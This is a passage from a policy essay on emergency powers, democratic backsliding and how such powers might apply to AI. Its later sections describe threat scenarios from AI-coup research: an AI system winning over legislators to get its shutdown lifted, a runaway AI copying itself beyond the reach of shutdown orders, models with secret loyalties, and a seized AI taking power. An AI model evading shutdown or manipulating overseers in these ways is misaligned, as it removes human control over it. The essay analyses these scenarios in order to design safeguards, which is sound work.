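The earlier version also reported that democracy collapsed in 86 percent of the declines that coincided with an emergency. That figure means little without the collapse rate for declines that didn't. If that rate were 80 percent, for example, the emergency would have added very little to the risk of collapse.

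### What a 75 percent increase means

A large relative increase in risk can be a small absolute one if the starting risk is low. Suppose a decline begins each year in 2 of every 100 democracies with no emergency in force. This assumption is plausible because, if about 60 democracies existed in a typical year, 54 declines over 43 years come to roughly 2 percent a year. A 75 percent increase raises the risk to 3.5 percent. Suppose also that emergencies are in force in a tenth of all country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

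| | No emergency | Emergency in force |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a decline begins in a given year | 2% | 3.5% |
| Chance that one begins within ten years | 18% | 30% |
| Expected declines in 1,000 country-years | 18 (in 900 country-years) | 3.5 (in 100 country-years) |

In this example, a one-year emergency adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk that a democracy starts to decline, and about 96 of 100 democracies get through the year without doing so. A ten-year emergency adds about 12 points. If the yearly risk stays constant, which nobody has established, the length of an emergency matters much more than the decision to declare one.

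Most declines in the example also begin without any emergency. Abolishing emergency powers would prevent only one or two of the 21 or 22 declines, even if emergencies caused the whole difference in risk. This doesn't make the extra risk acceptable, because losing a democracy does great harm and is hard to reverse. But a declaration of emergency doesn't mean that democracy will probably fail.

### Which came first

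Emergencies may not cause the whole difference. A leader who is already weakening democracy has more reason to declare an emergency. A coup attempt or an insurgency can also lead to an emergency and damage democracy by itself. In either case, emergencies and democratic decline would occur together even if the emergency powers did no harm.

The dates of some well-known declines show how serious this problem is. The first column below comes from van Lit's *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (2026), which used V-Dem's records of falling democracy scores. The second comes from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country comparison.

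| Country | Decline begins, van Lit | Decline begins, Israel Democracy Institute | Major use of emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 1998 | 1999 | 1999 |
| Turkey | 2005 | After the government's first term, 2002–2007 | 2016 |
| Hungary | 2006 | 2010 | 2015 |
| India | 2009 | 2014 | 2018 |
| South Korea | 2008, and again in 2019 | 2013 | 2024 |

In every row, van Lit's date comes before the emergency, usually by many years. The two sources' dates differ by up to five years, and van Lit's date for Hungary falls four years before Viktor Orbán's government took office. If experts cannot agree on when a decline started, researchers will have trouble using a statistical model to tell whether an emergency came before it.

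The emergencies could still do harm. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's government used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000, according to Lührmann and Rooney's earlier account. Voters then approved a new constitution that gave the president much stronger powers, while the emergency still restricted political activity. President Erdoğan had been weakening his opponents for years, but he probably could not have done all this so quickly under ordinary law.

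The Israel Democracy Institute similarly concludes that emergencies sped up and deepened democratic decline. Its evidence cannot show how often this happens, because it chose five countries where democracy had already declined. It acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact and that others have declined without an emergency.

The statistics could also understate the harm because researchers usually count only declared emergencies, and governments can get similar powers in other ways. In 2000 Venezuela's National Assembly passed a temporary law that let President Hugo Chávez legislate by himself, and he issued 49 decrees under it. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that many governments used executive decrees instead of a state of emergency during the first wave of COVID-19. Counting only declared emergencies would put these governments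 in the group with no emergency, which would make that group look more dangerous and the difference between the groups smaller.

The United States distorts the count in the opposite way, because its many sanctions emergencies change little in domestic politics. A dataset that treats them the same as Turkey's 2016 emergency groups together very different kinds of emergency.

### Earthquakes as an experiment

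Researchers cannot assign emergencies and constitutions to countries at random. Natural disasters are a partial substitute, because a leader who wants more power cannot cause an earthquake.

Bjørnskov and Voigt used this idea to test the index of emergency powers they introduced in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. The index averages six scores. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent, and what events justify it. The other three measure the powers it gains: whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media.

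They then looked at deaths in natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, a total of 1,511 country-years. They controlled for the number of people each disaster affected, income, population, type of government and other factors. If emergency powers work as intended, governments with more of them should save more lives.

The research found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. In serious disasters, these countries also had worse records on physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture and political imprisonment. The rules on declaring an emergency had no clear overall relationship with deaths, although large earthquakes and floods killed more people where it was easy to declare an emergency.

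This is the most direct evidence against the usual case for emergency powers, but it has an important weakness. If using the powers caused deaths, the effect should be strongest where governments had declared an emergency, yet the results were about the same whether or not they had. The estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, so they may hide an effect. But a broad emergency clause might also be a sign of something else, such as a habit of secrecy, that makes a government worse at handling floods.

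People write constitutions with reasons for their choices, even though earthquakes may strike at random. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether disaster-prone countries had written broader emergency clauses and found no sign that they had, which rules out one obvious explanation. But their analysis still relies largely on comparing different countries rather than following the same country before and after a change in its constitution.

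Earlier research on repression was also inconclusive. Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less likely to resort to repression if their constitutions had emergency provisions. In 2004 Keith and Poe found more human rights abuses where those provisions placed tighter limits on the executive. This is probably because drafters write tight limits in countries where they already expect abuse, not because the limits cause it.

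Bjørnskov and Voigt's results on when governments declare emergencies are easier to interpret. Governments declare them more often when the constitution makes it easy. About half the world's states declared one in the first half of 2020, although the others faced the same virus. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that political incentives explained much of the pattern, as in earlier emergencies, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

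### What happened in the pandemic

Researchers following Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, have argued that law cannot really restrain a government in a crisis. In *The Bound Executive* (2020), Ginsburg and Versteeg tested this claim by surveying responses to the pandemic in more than 100 countries. They recorded the legal basis of each response and whether courts, legislatures, or regional and local governments had pushed back.

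In many countries, courts insisted on correct procedure, weighed restrictions against public health, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Ginsburg and Versteeg's shorter account, *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, adds that courts supervised decisions to postpone elections. Legislatures questioned ministers and in many countries passed new laws for the pandemic.

The survey is good evidence that checks can operate in an emergency, but weaker evidence that they changed much. It covers only the first months, and a check can come too late. British MPs, for example, did not debate England's first lockdown rules until weeks after they took effect. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* raises a separate objection, that local governments are executives too and may be abusing power instead of restraining it when they ignore national policy or impose harsher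 rules.

V-Dem counted violations of democratic standards instead of checks. These violations included censorship, discrimination, abusive enforcement and limits on the legislature. In April 2020, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline, 34 at medium risk and 47 at no risk. By the end of June, Edgell, Grahn and colleagues (2020), in *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding*, found that most democracies had committed no violations or only minor ones. A year later, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, found that violations across 144 countries had mostly come early and then declined. The Middle East and North Africa, and Asia and the Pacific, had the worst averages throughout.

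The early ratings were warnings and did not measure damage to democracy. The V-Dem Institute states on its *Pandemic Backsliding* data page that its pandemic indices do not estimate a country's level of democracy. The data stop in June 2021, so they leave out the later part of longer emergencies, including most of Hungary's.

These findings are compatible with Bjørnskov and Voigt's more pessimistic ones, because a court can strike down a curfew in a country where the government is also silencing journalists. Averages across all countries also hide a difference between governments. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* looked at derogations, formal notices that a state is suspending some of its duties under a human rights treaty. It found that they helped limit abuse in stable democracies, but did not always do so where democracy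 was already declining. The safeguard was least reliable in the countries that most needed it, as the individual cases also suggest.

### Do courts and legislatures make a difference?

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* covers consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, such as unrest, but not with those declared over natural disasters. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency provisions had certain design features. These findings fit South Korea in 2024 and India in 1975 well. They fit Hungary less well, because its government gained years of decree powers through an emergency declared over a virus.

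Van Lit's results give less reason to hope that better institutions can protect democracy. The study took 50 cases since about 1990 in which an elected government began to weaken democracy, and looked for a similar country where democracy did not decline. One comparison paired Hungary in 2004 and 2005 with Albania in 2013 and 2014. Van Lit made 21 sets of these comparisons, letting one factor differ in each set and keeping related factors as similar as possible.

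No single formal institution, including courts and legislatures, had a clear protective effect. Only lower political polarization was consistently protective. By one estimate, reducing polarization by a tenth of the scale would cut the odds of decline by about 80 percent.

That estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 22 to 96 percent, and each set contained at most 48 matched pairs. With 21 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one positive result. Polarization met that threshold in all six of van Lit's statistical models, but the models reused the same matched countries, so they are not six independent confirmations. Van Lit also warns that finding no evidence for an institution's effect does not show that it has none.

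Peltz and van Lit could both be right, because Peltz asked whether governments abused emergencies, while van Lit asked whether a decline began at all, with or without an emergency. A court might do little to stop a leader from gradually taking over state media but still be able to release people the police detained illegally. Institutions may also work only in combination, which a method that varies one at a time would miss. In South Korea, the Assembly's legal power needed an opposition majority, a crowd and some hesitant soldiers to be effective.

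Polarization is nevertheless a plausible explanation for many of the failures, because members who regard the other party as a danger to the country will tolerate a lot from their own leader. House Republicans who disliked tariffs still voted to block floor votes on the tariff emergencies, and nearly all of Indira Gandhi's party voted for her emergency.

### The rules that remain untested

The biggest gap in the cross-country studies is on time limits. None of the six parts of Bjørnskov and Voigt's index measures how long an emergency can last or what happens if nobody acts, so their results cannot show whether it is better for emergency powers to lapse unless renewed or to continue unless revoked. V-Dem's pandemic data cannot show this either, because its researchers counted an expansion of executive power without a sunset clause and oversight as a violation in itself. A country with sunset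 clauses would score better by definition, even if the clauses did not change how its government behaved.

The individual cases are still the best evidence on these rules. They show that legislatures nearly always renew emergency powers, but not how many emergencies governments never declared because they expected to lose the vote. A better study would follow countries that changed their default, as Hungary has done several times since 2020, though there may be too few such countries for reliable results.

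The statistics and the cases agree best on scope, and both support limiting the powers a government gains in an emergency. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's data, governments with broader powers did not save more lives, and Hungary used its broad powers on bus taxes and teachers' strikes. The case for any particular deadline or majority depends much more on judgment.

Neither the cases nor the cross-country studies include an emergency involving a dangerous AI system. The main datasets end between 2011 and 2021 and cover wars, unrest, disasters and disease. Ginsburg and Versteeg thought checks on the executive worked in the pandemic partly because it moved slowly, information was spread across the country, and the national government needed local officials to carry out its policies. If an AI crisis lasted only a few days and one company held most of the evidence, none of those conditions would apply.

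## Arguments for and against advance emergency powers over AI

No government is known to have used an AI emergency law in a real emergency, so the case for such a law depends largely on argument and on comparisons with other crises.

### Why agree on the rules early

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to want strong protections while they are behind a "veil of ignorance" about who will be in a position to seize power. In practice this uncertainty is already fairly limited, because politicians know who is president now and the leading AI companies know that they are leading. It will shrink further, and someone who already controls a decisive AI system has little to gain from neutral rules, which is a reason to start writing those rules soon.

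A defined power might also replace improvised ones. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* criticizes US officials for never settling on clear principles for their response. After the Federal Reserve stepped in to prevent the collapse of the bank Bear Stearns, former Fed chairman Paul Volcker said the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers." The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 similarly stretched export law. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a defined process.

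Even if an AI emergency law sets strict limits, officials may act under a looser law instead, as they did in South Africa and the United Kingdom during the pandemic. The same limits would therefore have to cover shutdowns ordered under export controls or sanctions.

Clear authority should also save time. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact or whether they would be taken seriously. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained in AI threats, auditors inside the companies, written triggers for action, a clear division of work between agencies, and regular drills. Most of this requires no emergency power. Emergency authority matters at the next step, when an agency believes the warning and has to decide whether it may act. If the law is clear on this, the parties can still argue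 about the facts, but they don't have to argue about who is in charge.

### Ackerman's emergency constitution

Bruce Ackerman's 2004 proposal is still the fullest design for limiting how long an emergency lasts. He wrote it for terrorist attacks, after which the government could briefly detain suspects on less evidence than usual, to prevent a second attack and calm the public. After a week or two of executive action, the legislature would have to keep renewing the emergency by increasingly large majorities, up to 80 percent.

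The rising threshold is meant to affect behavior long before it ends an emergency. Ackerman expects almost everyone to vote yes just after an attack. A legislator who has voted yes twice can later vote no without looking weak on terrorism. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully from the first week. The governing party will also find it harder to campaign as the country's savior if the emergency depends on its opponents' support.

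After an emergency lapses, the design would require a new one to win the same share of votes that the old one had reached, with this requirement falling by one step every two months. Without this rule, a government could let an emergency expire and start again with a simple majority, much as Hungary's government restarted its pandemic emergency in February 2021.

Ackerman recognized that the threshold gives a government more reason to hide its mistakes. He therefore proposed giving the opposition a majority on the oversight committees. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would choose one. In the United States, "the opposition" would mean the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress. The committees would see every document immediately and report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary.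 After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would publish its findings within a year.

This part would suit an AI emergency well, because a company and a few officials might hold nearly all the evidence. The committees would need their own technical staff to interpret that evidence.

It is less clear that Ackerman's thresholds would suit an AI emergency. He designed them for attacks that terrify people but do not threaten the state's survival, and he accepted that a much broader grant of power may be plausible when survival is at stake. Some AI emergencies might threaten the state's survival.

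### The blocking minority

The table applies Ackerman's thresholds to a 100-seat chamber where every member votes. The last column covers the case where 15 members already oppose the emergency for reasons of their own.

| Votes needed to continue | When this first applies | Members who can end it | Further members needed if 15 already oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | After 1 to 2 weeks | 50 | 35 |
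| 60 | After about 2 to 3 months | 41 | 26 |
| 70 | After about 4 to 5 months | 31 | 16 |
| 80 | After about 6 to 7 months | 21 | 6 |

At the 80 percent stage, 21 members of a 100-member legislature can stop a would-be autocrat whom the other 79 support, but they can also end an order that keeps a dangerous AI system switched off, even if those 79 are right about the danger.

If 15 of the 21 members needed to block a renewal were already opposed, perhaps because they distrusted the president or had data centers in their districts, an AI system trying to get itself restarted would have to win over only six more. It could do this without bribes or threats, by giving each of them a persuasive analysis concluding that the danger had passed. In the US Congress the six could be in either chamber, since both would have to approve a renewal. A company that was losing money could try the same thing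 without help from an AI.

Ackerman's scheme also assumes that ending an emergency too early is safer than ending it too late. This is reasonable for detention, because the police can still investigate and arrest people under ordinary law. But if a dangerous AI system goes back online too early, it might copy itself to computers where no shutdown order can be enforced. Keeping a safe system off two months too long could cost a lot of money and disrupt services, but its owner can usually switch it back on.

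The problem is smaller than the table suggests, partly because the high thresholds take effect late. In a crisis that lasted a few weeks, emergency powers would need only the majority vote.

Second, Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment had no chance in the United States and proposed an ordinary statute instead, which cannot bind a later Congress. If 79 percent of members in both houses believed a system was dangerous, they could pass a new law to keep it switched off, and a permanent law is a better basis for a ban that has already lasted six months. But an autocrat with a loyal majority could repeal the thresholds the same way. South Africa guards against this by keeping its 60 percent rule in the constitution.

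For AI, the rule on new emergencies should be changed to apply to each system separately. Otherwise, if an order against one company's model lapsed at the 80 percent stage and a different company's model escaped the following week, the government would need 80 percent of the vote to continue its response to the second model. With this change, however, officials could try to present an old case as a new one.

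### Lower thresholds for narrower orders

One remedy is to make the threshold depend on what an order does. A simple majority could keep a single named AI system switched off, and the rising thresholds would apply only to powers over people, such as detention, searches and censorship. An AI system would then need the support of 50 of the 100 members, instead of 21, to end the shutdown.

The drawback is weaker protection against a government with a small, loyal majority, which could keep a competitor's or critic's system switched off for as long as it liked. A final limit of perhaps a year would help. After that, only a new law could keep the system off.

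Orders aimed at systems are also hard to separate from orders aimed at people. Millions of people may use a model to read the news, run a business or write to their representatives, so switching it off restricts them too. One workable test is whether an order treats all users alike. An order to cut off certain accounts and the June 2026 order against foreign users both single people out, so both would fall under the stricter rule.

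A legislature could also allow outcomes between a full shutdown and a full restart. If a renewal won 60 percent when it needed 70, the system could stay off the public internet while outside experts tested it under a court's supervision. Winning over six members would then achieve much less. But a small panel of testers might be easier to mislead than a legislature, and it would probably depend on the developer for much of its information.

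A fixed end date with no further renewal would be simpler, but it seems a poor choice for AI. Poland's constitution, for example, allows the president to declare an emergency for 90 days and permits one extension of 60. Ackerman objects that officials will be tempted to break a law that ends an emergency regardless of what is happening.

### Posner and Vermeule: politics restrains presidents, statutes do not

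The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think written rules mostly can't restrain a government in a crisis, contrary to what all these designs assume. Their paper *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the responses to September 11 and to the 2008 financial crisis. In both, the public demanded fast action, and members of Congress and judges knew that they understood less than the executive did. In Posner and Vermeule's view, this leaves rational legislators and judges "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive."

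The courts' record partly supports Posner and Vermeule. The Supreme Court did not decide a case about the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It ruled against the government over Guantánamo detainees in 2006 and 2008 but did not order anyone's release. President George W. Bush claimed less power in 2008 than in 2001, which Posner and Vermeule attribute mainly to his loss of popularity and credibility rather than to changes in the law.

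Posner and Vermeule's book *The Executive Unbound* extends the argument to ordinary times. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, explains their reasoning that presidents need voters to believe in their good motives, so a well-meaning president will share power with opponents or release information to prove those motives. In *The Executive Unbound, revisited*, Posner and Vermeule later cited a dozen presidential actions since 2011 as support, including military action in Libya and an immigration policy that resembled a bill Congress had refused to pass. These examples show presidents pushing past Congress, but they cannot show how often the law restrained presidents.

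Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, adds that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If frightened politicians can't resist passing repressive laws, they may also weaken Ackerman's safeguards after the next attack.

Huq's reply begins with the 2008 financial crisis. On September 25, just after officials had explained that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee in front of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and pleaded for Congress to act. The problem was urgent and highly technical, so if presidents could simply ignore the law in a crisis, this was the time to do it. The House at first rejected the administration's $700 billion plan, and Congress then passed it with additional oversight and some unrelated tax breaks.

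Posner and Vermeule think the legislature complained here and then gave in. But Huq also cites cases in which a president was held back. In 2011 President Obama refused to raise the federal debt limit alone, although Posner and Vermeule had publicly urged him to. Congress also kept him from emptying the Guantánamo prison by restricting how he could spend money. Huq accepts that the law often fails to restrain presidents, but thinks that it works together with politics and that neither is enough alone.

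The record of other emergencies fits Huq's view better. The Supreme Court stopped President Trump's tariffs while his party in Congress mostly avoided a vote, and South Korea's opposition had a clear constitutional rule to use against martial law. As for Vermeule's objection, Congress did pass the National Emergencies Act in a calmer period. A later majority can repeal such safeguards, but it has to do so openly, which at least warns the public.

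If Posner and Vermeule are nonetheless right, an advance law would do little to restrain a president in an AI crisis, but neither would refusing to pass one, because the president would find the power somewhere else. Their theory also depends on voters being able to judge a president's motives. Voters would struggle to do so if the evidence about an AI system were secret, so laws that require reports and recorded votes would be useful even if the theory is right.

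### Acting outside the law

In 2003 the law professor Oren Gross proposed instead that in an extreme emergency, officials might do better to break the law openly than to stretch it. The public could then approve what they did, and if it refused, the officials could face legal liability. Mark Tushnet, another law professor, suggested something similar. The advantage is that the illegal act would stay an exception, whereas if a court finds a legal excuse for it, later governments can rely on the ruling.

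Applied to AI, this approach would let an official stop a system that fits no legal definition, which matters because any list of AI emergencies written today will leave something out. It would also discourage needless orders, since the official would be taking a personal risk.

Ackerman replies that lawbreaking could escalate once officials treat it as a virtue. They might stir up more fear to win the public's approval, which could end in permanent arbitrary rule. AI adds two difficulties. When a few hours matter, engineers at a data center may refuse an order that the government itself calls illegal, or wait for a lawyer. And approval afterward means something only if the public can still refuse it, but an official who took control of the strongest AI systems during the emergency might not need the public's approval.

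An advance law could include part of Gross's idea by making officials personally liable if they knowingly invent the evidence for an order, and by requiring a public inquiry after every use of the powers. No law can rule out someone acting without authority, but a good one would make this necessary less often.

### When the exception becomes normal

Many critics, including Ackerman, fear that exceptional powers become ordinary ones, and the long US emergencies and France's 2017 counterterrorism law give this fear plenty of support. Good intentions can also help make these powers ordinary. In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, Schmidt and Kimbrell criticize Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos's law review article "Emergency Powers for Good." Chachko and Linos acknowledge that governments often abuse emergency powers, but Schmidt and Kimbrell read them as defending unlawful uses with better aims. If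 each party accepts the uses it likes, the standard for what counts as an emergency will drop whichever party is in power.

An AI shutdown power could quickly become routine, because AI systems misbehave often and officials will get the blame for incidents they ignore. It could become routine even without officials issuing any orders, if companies changed their models whenever an official mentioned the power.

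The best reply is that having no law does not prevent this. Anthropic's private agreement of June 2026 came from an improvised order. A law could require officials to publish every order, and every formal request backed by the threat of one, after a short delay if secrecy mattered. It could also leave common, low-risk incidents to ordinary safety rules, which would reduce the pressure to call everything an emergency but probably not remove it.

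### What AI changes

Emergency powers have always needed people to carry them out, who can refuse or delay. In 1973 two senior Justice Department officials left their posts rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and in 2024 some South Korean soldiers were slow to obey orders against parliament. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one leader. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, which the systems that existed when they wrote were far from doing.

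A leader could stage a coup with only part of the army automated. In 1967, 60 soldiers were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Such coups succeed when other forces do not intervene.

Davidson and colleagues expect less scrutiny in a crisis, when a head of state might rush AI systems into government under emergency powers. In one of their scenarios, a leader uses AI to carry out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and then invokes emergency powers. A court in Seoul has found that President Yoon approved drone flights to provoke North Korea and create a similar pretext.

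AI could also make existing emergency laws more dangerous, even if their text stays the same. Governments leave some of their powers partly unused because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labor would remove that limit. A power to inspect every company's records may be harmless when a government has fifty inspectors, but it may become oppressive if AI can do the work of a million.

The wording of emergency laws matters more if AI systems carry them out. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. But they warn that a system that follows the letter of the law might accept a loophole that human soldiers would not take seriously. A clause allowing "all necessary measures" could be such a loophole. An AI emergency law should therefore state explicitly that it does not authorize action against the legislature, the courts or an election.

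These possibilities also weaken Posner and Vermeule's case. According to Harvard Law School's *New book by Vermeule and Posner*, they predicted a stronger presidency that would not degenerate into "some sort of Caesarism." Their confidence depends on public opinion and elections, which a president with sole access to highly persuasive AI could manipulate.

Shutdown powers also create a risk, because whoever controls them can exempt their own systems. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that, once AI has completely taken over AI research, the first four months would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that is roughly right, a president could switch off every system except a favored one for two months and give its owner a decisive lead. Sunset clauses offer little protection against this kind of abuse, because the lead would remain after the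 order expired.

The law should apply one standard to all systems, including the government's own, and let someone other than the president start the process against government systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would do neither, because it covers only commercial systems.

But Davidson and colleagues also give a reason to want a shutdown power. In some of their scenarios, the head of an AI company seizes control, and a government that could not legally stop the company's systems would struggle to resist. Such a plot would be hard to detect in time if the company's models had secret loyalties, which a developer could build in so that a model serves one person while appearing to serve everyone.

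### Switching AI off and taking it over

An order to switch an AI system off is generally less risky than an order to seize or direct it. A shutdown gives the government no new ability to spy, hack or persuade, users notice it at once, and a court can reverse most of its effects. An official who takes over a powerful system gains all its abilities, may be able to use them in secret, and can use them to avoid giving the system back.

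| Order | What officials gain | Main risk of abuse | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a named system | Nothing they can use directly | They shut down rivals and spare their own systems | One standard for all systems; renewal by simple majority |
| Lock down the data center and weights | Physical control | They copy the weights or never leave | An outside custodian and a date for return |
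| Change a system's answers or cut off certain users | Influence over what people can read and do | They silence critics | Exclude changes to political answers; rising thresholds for the rest |
| Seize a system and run it | All of the system's abilities | They use it to stay in power | A vote of the legislature before it starts |

However, disabling a system can be enough for a coup if the system belongs to the people who would resist. Davidson and colleagues want legislatures, courts and the public to have access to strong AI so that no small group has sole access, and a shutdown order could undo that. If soldiers depend on AI for communications or advice, switching it off could keep them in their barracks. Even a shutdown should therefore need approval from outside the executive when the system is used by other branches of government or the armed forces.

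Officials can also use a shutdown order as a means of control by demanding unrelated changes before they lift it. The law could limit the conditions for lifting an order to fixing the fault that justified it, and let a court strike out any other conditions.

Switching an AI system off may not always be enough. If a runaway AI had copied itself across the internet, another company's best model might be the only tool able to find the copies, and that company might refuse to help. The government could first order the company to run the search itself, with outside observers, so that the company kept control of its model. The government would be justified in taking over the model only if that failed.

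A comment on LessWrong's page for *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it, and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. The AI might then take power for itself. Officials who relied on a seized model to manage an emergency could face the same problem, even if they had good intentions.

Davidson and colleagues advise against putting all advanced AI development into one government project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and say any such project should be designed to resist coups. That would mean spreading decisions among several people, giving auditors access to the models and their training data, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Governments cannot set up these safeguards in the first days of a crisis. Until the safeguards exist, an AI emergency law should probably leave out the power to seize and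 run AI systems, so that a president who wanted that power would have to ask the legislature for a new law.
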